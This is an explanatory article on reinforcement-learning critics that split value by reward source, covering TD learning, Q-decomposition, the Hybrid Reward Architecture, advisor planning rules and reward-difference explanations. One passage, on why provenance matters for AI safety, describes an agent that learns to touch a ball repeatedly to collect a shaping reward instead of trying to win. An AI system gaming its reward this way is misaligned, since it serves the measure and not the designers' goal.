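# Critics That Split Value by Reward Source: General Value Functions, Decomposed Critics, Separate Value Heads and Goal-Conditioned Values

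## What does an ordinary value estimate leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying things out and receiving numerical feedback. The system is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step, the agent observes the current situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and observes a new state. The agent isn't told which action would have been correct. It chooses actions using a policy, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action.

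Rewards often come late. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook, gives the case of a drone that works as a flying base station for phone users. Its battery is low. It can stay above a dense crowd and keep earning reward until the power fails, or it can fly off to recharge and earn less for a while. An agent that looked only at the next reward would stay. For this reason the agent's objective is the return, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

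Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two purposes for the discount: it keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching a reward sooner. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. With γ at 1, timing doesn't matter, so in a maze with one prize, every route that eventually reaches it has the same return, and the agent can't use the values to choose between them.

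The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy from there on. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Both expectations average over randomness in the environment and in the policy. Both values also depend on the policy, which is easy to forget because people usually write them without naming it.

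### A key, a door and a treasure

An agent starts in state S. If it goes right, it reaches K, which has a key, then D, which has a door, then T, which has a treasure worth 10, and the episode ends. If it goes left, it reaches a coin worth 2, and the episode ends. Every step uses 1 unit of energy. The agent receives each state's reward when it enters that state, and the discount is 0.9.

Working backwards from the treasure gives the values for an agent that goes right:

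- V(D) = 10 − 1 = 9
- V(K) = −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1
- V(S) = −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39

Going left is worth Q(S, left) = 2 − 1 = 1, so going right is much better. Each line for the right-hand route adds the reward for the next step to the discounted value of the state that step leads to. This is the Bellman equation, and nearly every method of learning values relies on it. The value of the next state already accounts for everything after it, so there is no need to add up the whole future at once.

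The step into K, which picks up the key, has a reward of −1, like any other step that ends without a prize, but K has a value of 7.1. K is an instrumental subgoal, a state worth reaching only because it leads to reward later.

### How treasure and energy become one number

The calculation above used a map of the maze. A learning agent has no map and must build its estimates from experience. The standard method is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent takes the reward it has just received, adds the discounted estimate for the state it has entered, and compares the total with its old estimate for the state it has left. The gap is the temporal-difference error:

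δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then adds a fraction of δ, set by the learning rate, to V(s). Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping.

Suppose every estimate starts at 0, the learning rate is 1 (so each update replaces the old estimate), and the agent goes right on three trips in a row.

| | V(S) | V(K) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
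| After trip 1 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| After trip 2 | −1.9 | 7.1 | 9 |
| After trip 3 | 5.39 | 7.1 | 9 |

On the first trip, the agent uses energy at every step and reaches the treasure only at the last, so only the estimate for D goes up. On the second trip, the step from K to D raises the estimate for K to −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The estimate for S gets worse on that trip because the agent updates it on arriving at K, while K's estimate is still −1, but it recovers on the third trip. Murphy works through a similar line of states with the same discount and a single reward of 1 at the end. There, too, the value moves back one state per episode, as 1, then 0.9, then 0.81.

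The agent loses the reasons behind a value as it learns. When it enters T, the table stores only 9, the treasure's 10 minus the energy penalty of 1. The update at K on the next trip uses that 9, so it would be the same if the treasure were worth 9 and the final step used no energy. Someone with the map can still work out that 7.1 is 9 from the treasure minus 1.9 for energy, but the agent has stored neither part.

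An ordinary value estimate loses this information because it adds the rewards together and keeps only the total. Monte Carlo estimation, the main alternative to bootstrapping, has the same problem. It waits until the end of the trip and uses the whole return that followed each state, but for K it also arrives at 7.1 and stores nothing else. Bootstrapping does make the loss harder to repair. A Monte Carlo learner has the complete trip available when it updates and could separate the rewards by source, whereas a temporal-difference learner has only one step of experience and a value estimate from its own table.

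Many current systems divide the agent into an actor and a critic. *Taxonomy and Trends*, a review of robotics research, describes the usual arrangement, in which the actor selects actions, the critic estimates their value, and the actor uses the temporal-difference error to improve its policy.

*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes that error as the critic's feedback on the actor's choices. On the first trip through the maze, the step into T produces an error of 9, and the actor becomes more likely to take that step again. Because the feedback is a single signed number, a prize of 10 with a penalty of 1 has the same effect on the actor as a prize of 9 with no penalty. Merging prize and penalty therefore affects what the agent learns to do as well as what an observer can tell from the number.

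### Whose behaviour does a value describe?

The agent would not have made the three trips in the table unprompted. After the first trip, its estimate for going right is −1, while its estimate for going left, which it hasn't tried, is still 0. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it goes left next, collects the coin for a net reward of 1, and never goes right again, even though it found the treasure on its first trip.

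Agents therefore explore, commonly by taking the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability. The behaviour policy, which generates the data, can then differ from the target policy, whose value is being estimated. On-policy methods use the same policy for both. SARSA, the standard on-policy method for learning Q, updates towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent will actually take next, even if it is random. Q-learning updates towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value of the next action that looks best, whichever action the agent then takes. It is therefore an off-policy method, one that learns about a target policy from data produced by a different behaviour policy. As Murphy notes, the data can even come from an older version of the agent or from another system's logs. With a table of values, Q-learning still converges on the best policy's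 values if the data keep covering every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

The value of a state depends on the policy the agent follows. If the agent tosses a fair coin at S to decide between left and right, the value of S is half of 5.39 plus half of 1, or 3.195. Under the best policy, it is 5.39. Both values are correct, and both can be estimated from the same trips through the maze.

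### Three questions that 7.1 cannot answer

The provenance of a value is the record of which reward it comes from, through which later states, and under which future behaviour. An ordinary critic's output includes none of this information, and each of the three parts is lost in a different way.

The 7.1 could come from a treasure two steps away, less the energy for the walk, or from a prize of 8.1 one step away, less the energy for that step. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, going up has a value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. These values don't show that going up brings one large reward after a wait, while going down brings a string of small ones that starts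 almost at once. The researchers propose a critic that predicts the expected reward at each coming step. Those predictions add up to the ordinary value but, as they point out, can't be recovered from it.

This matters outside toy mazes because designers often build rewards from several terms. For a network of drones, Bista sketches a reward that adds credit for service quality and subtracts weighted penalties for energy use, collisions and other violations. A fairly high total could mean good service with a few expected collisions or mediocre service with none, and an operator would want to know which.

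An ordinary value estimate leaves out which later states the agent expects to pass through. If a tunnel replaced the door, at the same distance and the same cost, K would still be worth 7.1. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) gives a short proof of this sort of ambiguity. In its example, an agent can go up or down from its starting state, there is no discounting, and the best continuation on either side has a return of 2. Both first moves have a value of 2, so a value of 2 at the start cannot reveal which path the agent expects to follow. The theorem covers only problems with more than one optimal policy, and exact ties of that kind are a special case. But different futures can produce the same value even without a tie between two actions, as the tunnel shows.

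Running the policy forward and watching where the agent goes often helps explain a value. However, Yau and colleagues point out that a simulation can differ from the experience that shaped the values, for instance when the test environment differs from the training one or when the agent learnt from a skewed store of past experience. They show this in blackjack with an agent that learnt from a small, fixed set of experience and stopped drawing cards too early. To find out why, they kept a running tally of the future states behind each value while the agent learnt Q. In this tally, going bust had extra weight. They had to collect the tally during training because it can't be extracted from the finished values.

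An ordinary value estimate doesn't show which future behaviour it depends on. The value of 7.1 at K applies to an agent that continues to the door and the treasure. Suppose the maze also lets the agent turn back at K, and its policy is to do so and then go left for the coin. Then V(K) = −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. The treasure and the energy penalty haven't changed, but the value of K has fallen from 7.1 to slightly below zero. Off-policy learning makes it harder for an observer to tell which policy the value depends on, because the agent may be exploring at random while its critic estimates values for a policy that the agent has never followed from start to finish.

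These questions overlap somewhat. A policy and a map of the environment together determine which later states are likely, and if the map includes the rewards, they also determine where the value comes from. But an observer rarely has such a map for a large system, and without one, answering any one of the three questions leaves much of the other two unanswered. For example, knowing that the 7.1 is treasure minus energy does not tell the observer whether the route goes through the door or the tunnel.

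This gap matters for AI safety because an observer who sees only a high value cannot tell whether the agent seeks a state for its own sake or for what it leads to. Murphy describes a football-playing agent whose designers add a reward for touching the ball. The agent may learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win. Both this agent and one that plays to score could assign a high value to being near the ball.

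Several critic designs keep some of the information that an ordinary value estimate leaves out. The most direct has a separate value output for each reward component, such as treasure or energy. Similar designs separate an agent's curiosity rewards from its task rewards, or separate reward from cost when developers fine-tune a language model. Each general value function has an explicit policy and stopping rule for its prediction, and an architecture called Horde learns many of these functions at once. Other networks take the goal as an input, and distributional critics predict the full distribution of possible returns instead of just the average.

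## How does a critic with one value per reward source work, and when do the values add up?

Suppose a designer writes the reward as a weighted sum of named signals:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each signal rᵢ is a reward component. In the maze with the key and the door, the components are treasure, coin and energy, and all the weights are 1. An ordinary critic receives only the total reward, r. A decomposed critic receives each component separately and learns a component value for it, which is the expected return from that component alone under a stated policy. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each component value by its weight and adds the results to get the composite value.

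The Bellman equation barely changes. There is now one line per component:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)], for i = 1, …, n

The n lines form a vector Bellman equation, in which a list of values equals the expected list of rewards plus the discounted list of next values. The next action a′ has no subscript, so all n lines use the same one, and most of these critics' successes and failures depend on this shared action.

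The agent can keep its component values in separate tables, in separate networks, or in one network with several outputs, as Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) note in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*. An output that predicts one component value is called a value head.

The table shows the three trips through the maze again, with each value written as (treasure, energy). It omits the coin, which adds nothing on the right-hand route.

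| | V(S) | V(K) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After trip 1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (10, −1) |
| After trip 2 | (0, −1.9) | (9, −1.9) | (10, −1) |
| After trip 3 | (8.1, −2.71) | (9, −1.9) | (10, −1) |

Adding the two numbers in any cell gives the ordinary critic's estimate at the same point in learning, including the temporary dip at S after the second trip. The agent now stores the two parts of the 7.1 at K separately, and at S it stores 8.1 and −2.71, which add up to 5.39. A prize of 8.1 one step from K would also give K a total of 7.1, but its vector would be (8.1, −1), so the agent can now distinguish the two cases. It still can't distinguish the door from the tunnel, because both give K the same vector.

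### When is the sum exact?

The sums in the table match for a reason that has nothing to do with mazes. Fix one policy π and take any single trip that it produces. The discounted rewards of that trip can be added up in either order, by time step or by component:

Σₜ γᵗrₜ = Σₜ γᵗ(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ,ₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(Σₜ γᵗrᵢ,ₜ)

So the return of the trip is the weighted sum of its component returns. (If trips never end, bounded rewards and a discount below 1 make the reordering safe.) Now average over all the trips that π can produce from state s after action a. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which gives

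Q^π(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ^π(s, a)

This step uses linearity of expectation, which holds even when the components depend on one another. In the maze, treasure and energy depend on each other because the treasure can only be reached by walking, which uses energy.

The proof uses the same discount for every component. If the energy component had a discount of 0.5, its value at K would be −1.5, and the component values would add up to 7.5, which would no longer match the agent's objective. The proof also uses the same policy for every component, and designers break this condition most often.

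The identity holds whether or not the components are informative. *Locality Matters* (2021), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, points out that a split always exists, because a designer can put the whole reward into one component and zero into all the others. The values then add up, but the agent has learnt nothing new about where they come from. Some splits are useful for learning but still mix the sources. Fatemi and Tavakoli discuss Log Q-Learning, which works with logarithms of values and therefore needs positive numbers, so it puts positive rewards in one channel and the sizes of negative rewards in another. If it received the total reward in the maze, the step into T would put 9 in the positive channel, with the treasure and the energy penalty already merged.

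Weights multiply errors as well as values, so Fatemi and Tavakoli warn that a small error in a heavily weighted channel can drown out the lighter ones. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, for example, rewards range from 10 points for a pellet to 5,000 for a banana. One remedy they describe for this wide range is to sort rewards into channels by size, scale each channel to lie between 0 and 1, and restore the sizes with weights such as 1, 10 and 100. An error of 0.02 in the top channel then shifts the composite value by 2, which is more than the largest single reward in the bottom channel.

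### What goes wrong when each component has its own best future?

An agent can receive two kinds of reward, A and B. If it goes left, it immediately receives 6 of each and the episode ends. If it goes right, it receives nothing and reaches a junction, where it can take 10 of A or 10 of B, but not both. The discount factor is 0.9. Going left is worth 6 + 6 = 12. Going right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, whichever reward the agent takes, so it should go left.

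If each component has its own Q-learning update, with the target rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′), the maximum in the update for A comes from the branch with A, and the maximum in the update for B comes from the branch with B. Each component value for going right is therefore 9. Each value is correct for an agent that pursues only that reward, but the agent can't take both branches.

| | A | B | Composite value |
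|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Right, each component maximised separately | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Right, both components under the joint policy | 9 | 0 | 9 |

With separate maximisation, the agent values going right at 18 and going left at 12, so it goes right, but it gets only 9. In the last row, the agent has settled on taking A at the junction, and both updates use that action. The value of B for going right is then 0, so the composite value of going right is 9, and the agent goes left.

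Separate maximisation replaces the maximum of a sum with a sum of maxima. For weights that aren't negative,

Σᵢ wᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s′, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s′, a)

The two sides are equal when a single action is best for every component with a positive weight. Otherwise the left side is larger, so the error always inflates the value of states where these components favor different actions.

The original maze contains a mild case. When each reward source is maximised separately, S is worth 8.1 for treasure (go right), 2 for the coin (go left) and −1 for energy (go left, the shorter trip). These add up to 9.1, but the best total the agent can get is 5.39. The agent still chooses correctly at S, because no decisions remain after the first step and so the value of each action is correct. If a corridor led to S, however, the value of the state before S would be based on the 9.1. The error appears one decision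 earlier than the conflict that causes it, which makes it hard to spot.

### Q-decomposition and its arbitrator

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. At every step, each subagent sends its Q-value for every possible action to a central arbitrator. The arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and selects the action with the largest sum.

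Russell and Zimdars argue that summing the subagents' values is better than having subagents recommend actions. At the junction, under the joint policy, A's values favour going right, 9 to 6, and B's favour going left, 6 to 0, so a vote would be tied. The sums favour going left, 12 to 9, because they include the size of each preference, which is 3 for A and 6 for B.

The method works if each subagent learns with Sarsa, the on-policy rule. Every update then uses the next action that the arbitrator chooses, so all the subagents evaluate the same behaviour. Russell and Zimdars report that this produces a globally optimal policy. With local Q-learning, each subagent's update uses its own best next action, and the overall behaviour is suboptimal. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes the name "illusion of control" for this failure to Russell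 and Zimdars.

A short calculation shows why the joint version is safe. Let a* be the action with the highest composite value in the next state. Each subagent applies

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*)]

where α is the learning rate. Multiply each line by its weight and add them all together. The component rewards become r, the component values become Q, and the result is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*)]

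Since a* maximises Q in the next state, this is ordinary Q-learning. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) study a broad family of such agents in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, and an early version of that paper proves this equivalence for subagents that all see the full state. When the values are stored in tables, the joint split therefore doesn't change what the agent learns to do. The agent takes as many trips to learn the maze as it would with an ordinary critic and needs n times the storage, but it also learns the separate values.

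Russell and Zimdars tested their design in two domains that need several behaviours to work together, which Laroche and colleagues list as racing and scheduling. The 2003 paper reports that the local Q-functions can sometimes use much smaller state and action spaces. Laroche and colleagues, however, say the subagents can't train on a local view of the state, which they count as a limitation. They make a related objection to local Sarsa, which Sprague and Ballard proposed for the same purpose in the same year. They argue that a learner that sees only part of the state can't accurately estimate a policy that depends on the rest of it.

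Adding up values also assumes that the designer will trade one component against another. Sometimes the designer instead wants a strict order of priority, so that no amount of saved energy makes up for a collision. Q-decomposition can't be used unchanged in this case, so *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition* first transforms the subtasks so that their values can be summed without violating the priorities.

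In the joint version with a plain weighted sum, a channel's value doesn't solve that channel's own maximisation problem. But once the joint policy has settled, the value satisfies the Bellman equation for that policy, so it is the expected return from that channel when the agent acts on the composite value. The 9 for treasure at K is an expected return of this kind. Fatemi and Tavakoli, whose algorithm also uses the jointly best action in every channel, conclude that a channel's value has no interpretation of its own, such as the expected return from that channel's rewards, and becomes meaningful only when recombined with the others. That conclusion seems too strong for the plain weighted sum.

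Their caution is more convincing while the policy is still changing, because the correct component values change with it. It also applies when actions tie. At the junction, taking A and taking B are equally good, and the composite value of going right is 9 either way. The vector is (9, 0) if the agent takes A, (0, 9) if it takes B, and (4.5, 4.5) if it tosses a coin. The optimal composite value doesn't determine the split, so an observer has to know how the agent breaks the tie to interpret it.

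### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) deliberately gave up Q-decomposition's guarantee of optimality. They argued that in some tasks the optimal value function is too complicated for a network to learn well. Very different value functions can lead to the same choices, so an agent might do better with a simpler function that leads to good choices most of the time. They call a training target "consistent" if acting on it is optimal and "semi-consistent" if acting on it is good but not optimal.

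Their architecture, HRA, has one value head per reward component and sums the heads to choose actions. In its basic form, each head learns by Q-learning with its own maximum, which is the separate maximisation that fails at the junction. Van Seijen and colleagues state that the summed target is generally not consistent.

Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a second target, in which every head estimates its component's return under a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Because all the heads then share one policy, the additivity proof applies, and the sum is exactly the random policy's value for the full reward. The agent itself picks the action with the highest sum, so it follows a different policy from the one its values describe. This works well enough at the junction. Each component is worth 4.5 for going right, and the total of 9 is below 12, so the agent goes left. The researchers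 were surprised to find that the agent also does well in many navigation tasks, even though its values assume that it will move at random.

The first test was a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. Each episode placed fruit on five of them, and the agent received 1 for each fruit it ate within 300 steps. HRA had ten heads, one per location. The comparison agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a single set of Q-values with a neural network. It used the same network as HRA, including the ten heads, but was trained only on the sum of the heads. HRA did clearly better. Its best results came from the random-policy target, while DQN did best with the usual optimal target.

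In another comparison on the same grid, the researchers removed irrelevant inputs from each head, leaving only the agent's position and whether there was fruit at that head's location. HRA improved, but DQN with the same trimmed network got worse, so the smaller inputs helped only when each head also had its own training signal.

Ms. Pac-Man was the larger test. The player steers through a maze, eats pellets and fruit, and avoids ghosts, except for short periods when they turn blue and can be eaten. Van Seijen and colleagues first extracted object positions from the screen. They then added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost and gave every object its own reward component.

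Building on the Horde architecture, HRA learnt close to 1,800 general value functions and calculated each object's value from them. Each function predicted a reward for reaching one particular location if the agent moved at random. To value a pellet, the agent looked up the function for the pellet's location and multiplied its output by 10, the pellet's points. For a ghost, it looked up the function for the ghost's current location and multiplied its output by −1,000.

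This arrangement was efficient because each location function has only about 1,000 states and fits in a table, while the full game has around 10⁷⁷ as the researchers encode it. But the component values correspond more loosely to the rewards they are named after. Ghosts move, but the lookup treats a ghost's current location as fixed, so the ghost's value measures how readily a random walk would reach that spot rather than the expected penalty from ghosts. Similarly, every fruit had a weight of 200, although the game awards between 100 and 5,000 points depending on the fruit.

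The plain sum worked badly. Scores rose quickly to about 10,000 and then started falling. When only a few pellets remained, the ghosts' large negative values outweighed everything else, and the agent avoided ghosts instead of finishing the level. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the combined values of all the edible objects to lie between 0 and 1 and lowering the ghost weight to −10. They also added two heads that were not based on game reward. One produced random values for the first 50 steps so that episodes would start differently, and the other gave a bonus to actions the agent had rarely tried. After these changes, the composite value no longer estimated the expected score under any policy.

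It still played very well by the standards of 2017. The table gives the scores from two tests, one starting from a fixed position and the other from random points in a human player's game. A3C was a widely used deep actor-critic method.

| | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human player | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best previously reported method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
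| A3C with raw pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

HRA trained on about 150 million frames, and A3C on 800 million. The scores in the two A3C rows are close, which suggests that reading the screen wasn't the main difficulty. Splitting the reward may not have been the whole solution, because HRA also had hand-chosen weights, location functions and knowledge of when each objective was complete, none of which A3C received. In a last experiment, van Seijen and colleagues added a head that recorded the action sequence whenever the agent cleared a level without losing a life, then gave those actions very high values the next time. The agent reached 999,990 points, the maximum the game can display. They present this as a way to exploit the fixed start, and it provides little evidence about decomposed critics.

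### Which future should each component value use?

HRA's two targets and Q-decomposition's joint updates are three ways to learn a separate value for each reward source. Laroche and colleagues compare them in one framework, where several learners, called advisors, send Q-values to an aggregator. The aggregator has the same role as Russell and Zimdars's arbitrator.

| Planning rule | Later behaviour behind each component value | Main weakness |
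|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The best actions for that component alone | Overestimates states where components conflict, so the agent may stall |
| Agnostic | Random actions | Undervalues routes where a random step could be disastrous |
| Empathic | The actions the aggregator chooses | No guarantee of convergence if advisors see only part of the state |

Egocentric planning can keep an agent from ever collecting a prize. Suppose an agent can collect a prize of 10, collect a different prize of 2, or stay where it is, and collecting either prize ends the episode. Each prize has its own advisor, whose value for staying is calculated as if the agent will collect that prize on the next step. With a discount of 0.9, the two values for staying are 9 and 1.8, which add up to 10.8. Collecting the larger prize is worth only 10, so the agent stays, and it makes the same choice at every later step.

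Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. With prizes r₁ and r₂, it arises here whenever the discount exceeds both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). They explain that the problem differs from the puzzle of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally attractive options. The prizes needn't be equal, as the example shows, and adding randomness to the agent's choices doesn't solve the problem.

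Attractors also occur in ordinary navigation. In another of their examples, three fruits lie equally far from the agent, with a wall on the remaining side. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, so the egocentric value of that move is γ + 2γ³. Bumping into the wall leaves the agent where it was and is worth 3γ², which is higher for any discount between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, moving is worth 2.358 and bumping into the wall 2.43, and this small difference is enough to keep the agent there forever.

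Egocentric planning can't stall when no action is ever worse, for any advisor, than losing a turn. Laroche and colleagues give the example of resource scheduling, where each advisor is responsible for the progress of one job. They also prove that a low enough discount prevents attractors in deterministic tasks where every action can be undone and no reward is negative. The limit is 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. For four directions of movement the limit is one third, which is so low that a reward of 1 shrinks to less than 0.005 after five discounted steps.

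**Agnostic planning** has no attractors, since all the advisors share the random policy, but it overestimates danger. An agent can safely cross a narrow bridge by walking straight, but a random walk on it would probably end in a fall, so the agent avoids the bridge.

**Empathic planning** uses the joint policy, like Q-decomposition. If every advisor observes the full state, it leads to the optimal policy for the whole task. The proof swaps the sum and the maximum as before, but here the swap is valid because every advisor's value follows the same jointly chosen action. If an advisor observes only its own fruit and the agent's position, it cannot determine the aggregator's next action and has to approximate it, so the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed.

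Laroche and colleagues tested all three rules on Pac-Boy, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man with 76 positions, up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives −10. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, but each fruit's advisor received as input only the agent's position and whether its fruit was still there.

With a discount of 0.9, the egocentric agent walked to the middle of the maze and stopped, moving only when a ghost came close. It avoided the ghost perfectly but scored barely better than a simple linear Q-learner. This was the attractor from the theory, though nobody had designed the task to produce one. The agnostic agent did better but rarely ate all the fruit, because it gave too much weight to distant ghosts. The empathic agent came close to optimal play after ten rounds of training, despite the missing guarantee, though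 it too had some trouble with the last few fruits.

An egocentric agent with a discount of 0.4 did just as well and finished about 20 turns sooner. The low discount made it head for the nearest fruit, which is a good rule in this game, but it also made the agent sensitive to noise in the rewards. A fruit five discounted steps away is worth about 0.01 at a discount of 0.4, compared with 0.59 at 0.9. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the egocentric agent could no longer distinguish the value of distant fruits from the noise. The empathic agent did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

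Empathic planning with partial views succeeded in one small game, which doesn't show that it works in general. The evidence for the egocentric failure does not rest on this game alone, because the algebra predicted it.

### When does splitting the value make learning easier?

When the values are stored in tables and all the components share a policy, splitting doesn't speed up learning. It helps when the agent has to generalise, and the usual explanation is that each component depends on only a few features of the state. For example, whether the agent gets a particular fruit depends on where the agent is and whether the fruit is there. A value function over those two facts is small, so the agent can learn it from little experience.

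*ALMA* (2022) studies teams that divide up a larger job, such as firefighters at several buildings. Once a firefighter is assigned a building, the reward for that subtask depends only on what happens there, so the value function can leave the other buildings out of its input. If all the buildings present the same kind of problem, what is learned at one also transfers more easily to the next.

A small experiment by Laroche and colleagues suggests that splitting the value by reward source accounts for only part of a decomposed critic's benefit. They trained a network on 1,000 states from a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, and gave it the correct values to imitate, so it didn't need to explore. One target was the optimal return, which requires finding the best order in which to visit the fruits. Another was the egocentric sum, which requires only the distance to each fruit. Agents that followed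 the exact optimal values collected fruit much more efficiently than agents that followed the exact egocentric ones. With only 1,000 examples, though, the egocentric target was easier to learn, even when the network predicted only the total. Predicting a separate value for each fruit sped up training further. So some of the advantage came from replacing the optimal values with a simpler function, which can be done without splitting the critic.

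The two aims of decomposition conflict here, because a component's value under the joint policy may depend on many features even when its reward depends on few. For example, how soon the agent will eat a fruit in the north-east corner depends on whether it goes to the south-west first, which depends on what other fruit is there. Similarly, the energy use at each moment of the drone that works as a flying base station depends on how it is flying. Its expected energy use over the next hour, however, depends on where the crowd is, because the crowd determines where it will fly.

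Egocentric planning keeps the inputs small by treating the rest of the task as if it didn't influence the agent's later choices. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes solving each subtask in isolation and adding up the values. The sum is a rough approximation, but it takes very little computation once the subtasks are solved. It works best when the subtasks rarely call for different next actions.

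Researchers who divide value by subtask instead of by reward source have met the same difficulty. The method in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* splits a task into a hierarchy of smaller ones. It learns much faster than ordinary Q-learning, but only to what the paper calls a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's solution is the best for that subtask considered alone. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) points out that this leaves out the rewards that arrive after a subtask has ended. Those rewards may depend on almost anything in the state and can be very hard to learn, but ignoring them risks seriously poor behaviour. In the maze, fetching the key is such a subtask, and the agent only spends energy during it. If there were two keys, one closer to the agent and the other closer to the door, a value that ignored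 everything after the pickup would always favour the one closer to the agent, however long the walk to the door afterwards.

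## What can designers and users learn from the separate values, and at what cost?

Van Seijen and colleagues split the value of a state mainly so that their agent would learn faster. The same split can help people understand an agent's choices, and several groups have split values for that reason alone. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, let programmers label each reward with a type, such as damage done to an enemy or received from one. A bar chart of an action's value for each reward type shows what the agent expects to gain and lose from that action. Later studies call these charts reward bars.

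### Why this action and not that one?

The bars for one action rarely settle why the agent preferred it, because the alternative may have had much the same bars. Erwig and colleagues therefore subtract one action's component values from the other's:

Δᵢ(s, a, b) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)

A reward difference explanation lists how much two actions differ in value for each reward source. In the maze with the key and the door, going right instead of left at S changes the value by +8.1 for treasure, −2 for the coin and −1.71 for energy. These differences add up to 4.39, the gap between the composite values of 5.39 for right and 1 for left.

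The list becomes hard to read with a dozen components, so Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Suppose the drone that works as a flying base station has a critic with five components and must choose between recharging and staying above the crowd.

| Component | Recharge | Stay | Difference |
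|---|---|---|---|
| Phone service | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Power failure | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Collisions | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| Energy use | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Airspace violations | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Composite value | 3 | 1 | +2 |

Phone service and energy use count against recharging, with a combined disadvantage of 8. To form the positive half of the explanation, we add advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds 8. Power failure gives 5, and collisions bring the sum to 9, so the positive half contains these two components. The negative half shows why both are necessary. Without collisions, the advantage would be only 5, and the loss of phone service, at 6, would outweigh it. So the drone recharges to avoid power failures and collisions, and it takes both to make up for the lost phone service. The explanation leaves out energy use and airspace violations.

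The positive half is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the total disadvantage. The negative half is the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum exceeds the sum of the positive half without its smallest member. Both halves are empty when the chosen action has no disadvantages.

Erwig and colleagues had used only the positive half. They tried it on a grid with fruit in eight fixed places and random lightning, which made nine reward types. In one state, a single fruit with an advantage of 0.14 was enough to justify going right instead of left, because the expected losses came to about 0.12. When they computed the explanation for all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, one reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases. A small grid with scattered fruit probably makes the method look better than it is, though. If every component matters to a choice, even the short explanation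 has to include all of them.

### The learning rule decides what the bars mean

The bars are misleading if the agent doesn't follow the policy that its component values estimate. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared HRA and decomposed Sarsa with their own rule, drQ, which updates every component using the next action with the highest total value.

Existing proofs that Q-learning converges also cover drQ's composite value. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, with values stored in tables, each component value also converges, to the expected return from that component under the optimal policy. The usual proof doesn't extend to the components because it relies on updates that steadily shrink the error, which the component updates may not do early in learning. The researchers showed that the component updates do shrink it steadily after a finite number of updates.

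Their first test was Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, which is small enough to calculate the correct component values exactly. The agents that used drQ and Sarsa learnt the best route, and their component values were very close to the correct ones. HRA's agent reached the cell directly below a treasure and then kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its bars showed that it stalled because HRA predicted extra reward from gold for every action except the one that would take the treasure and end the episode, as if the agent could go back for the gold and still get the treasure. Laroche and colleagues had predicted this stalling algebraically.

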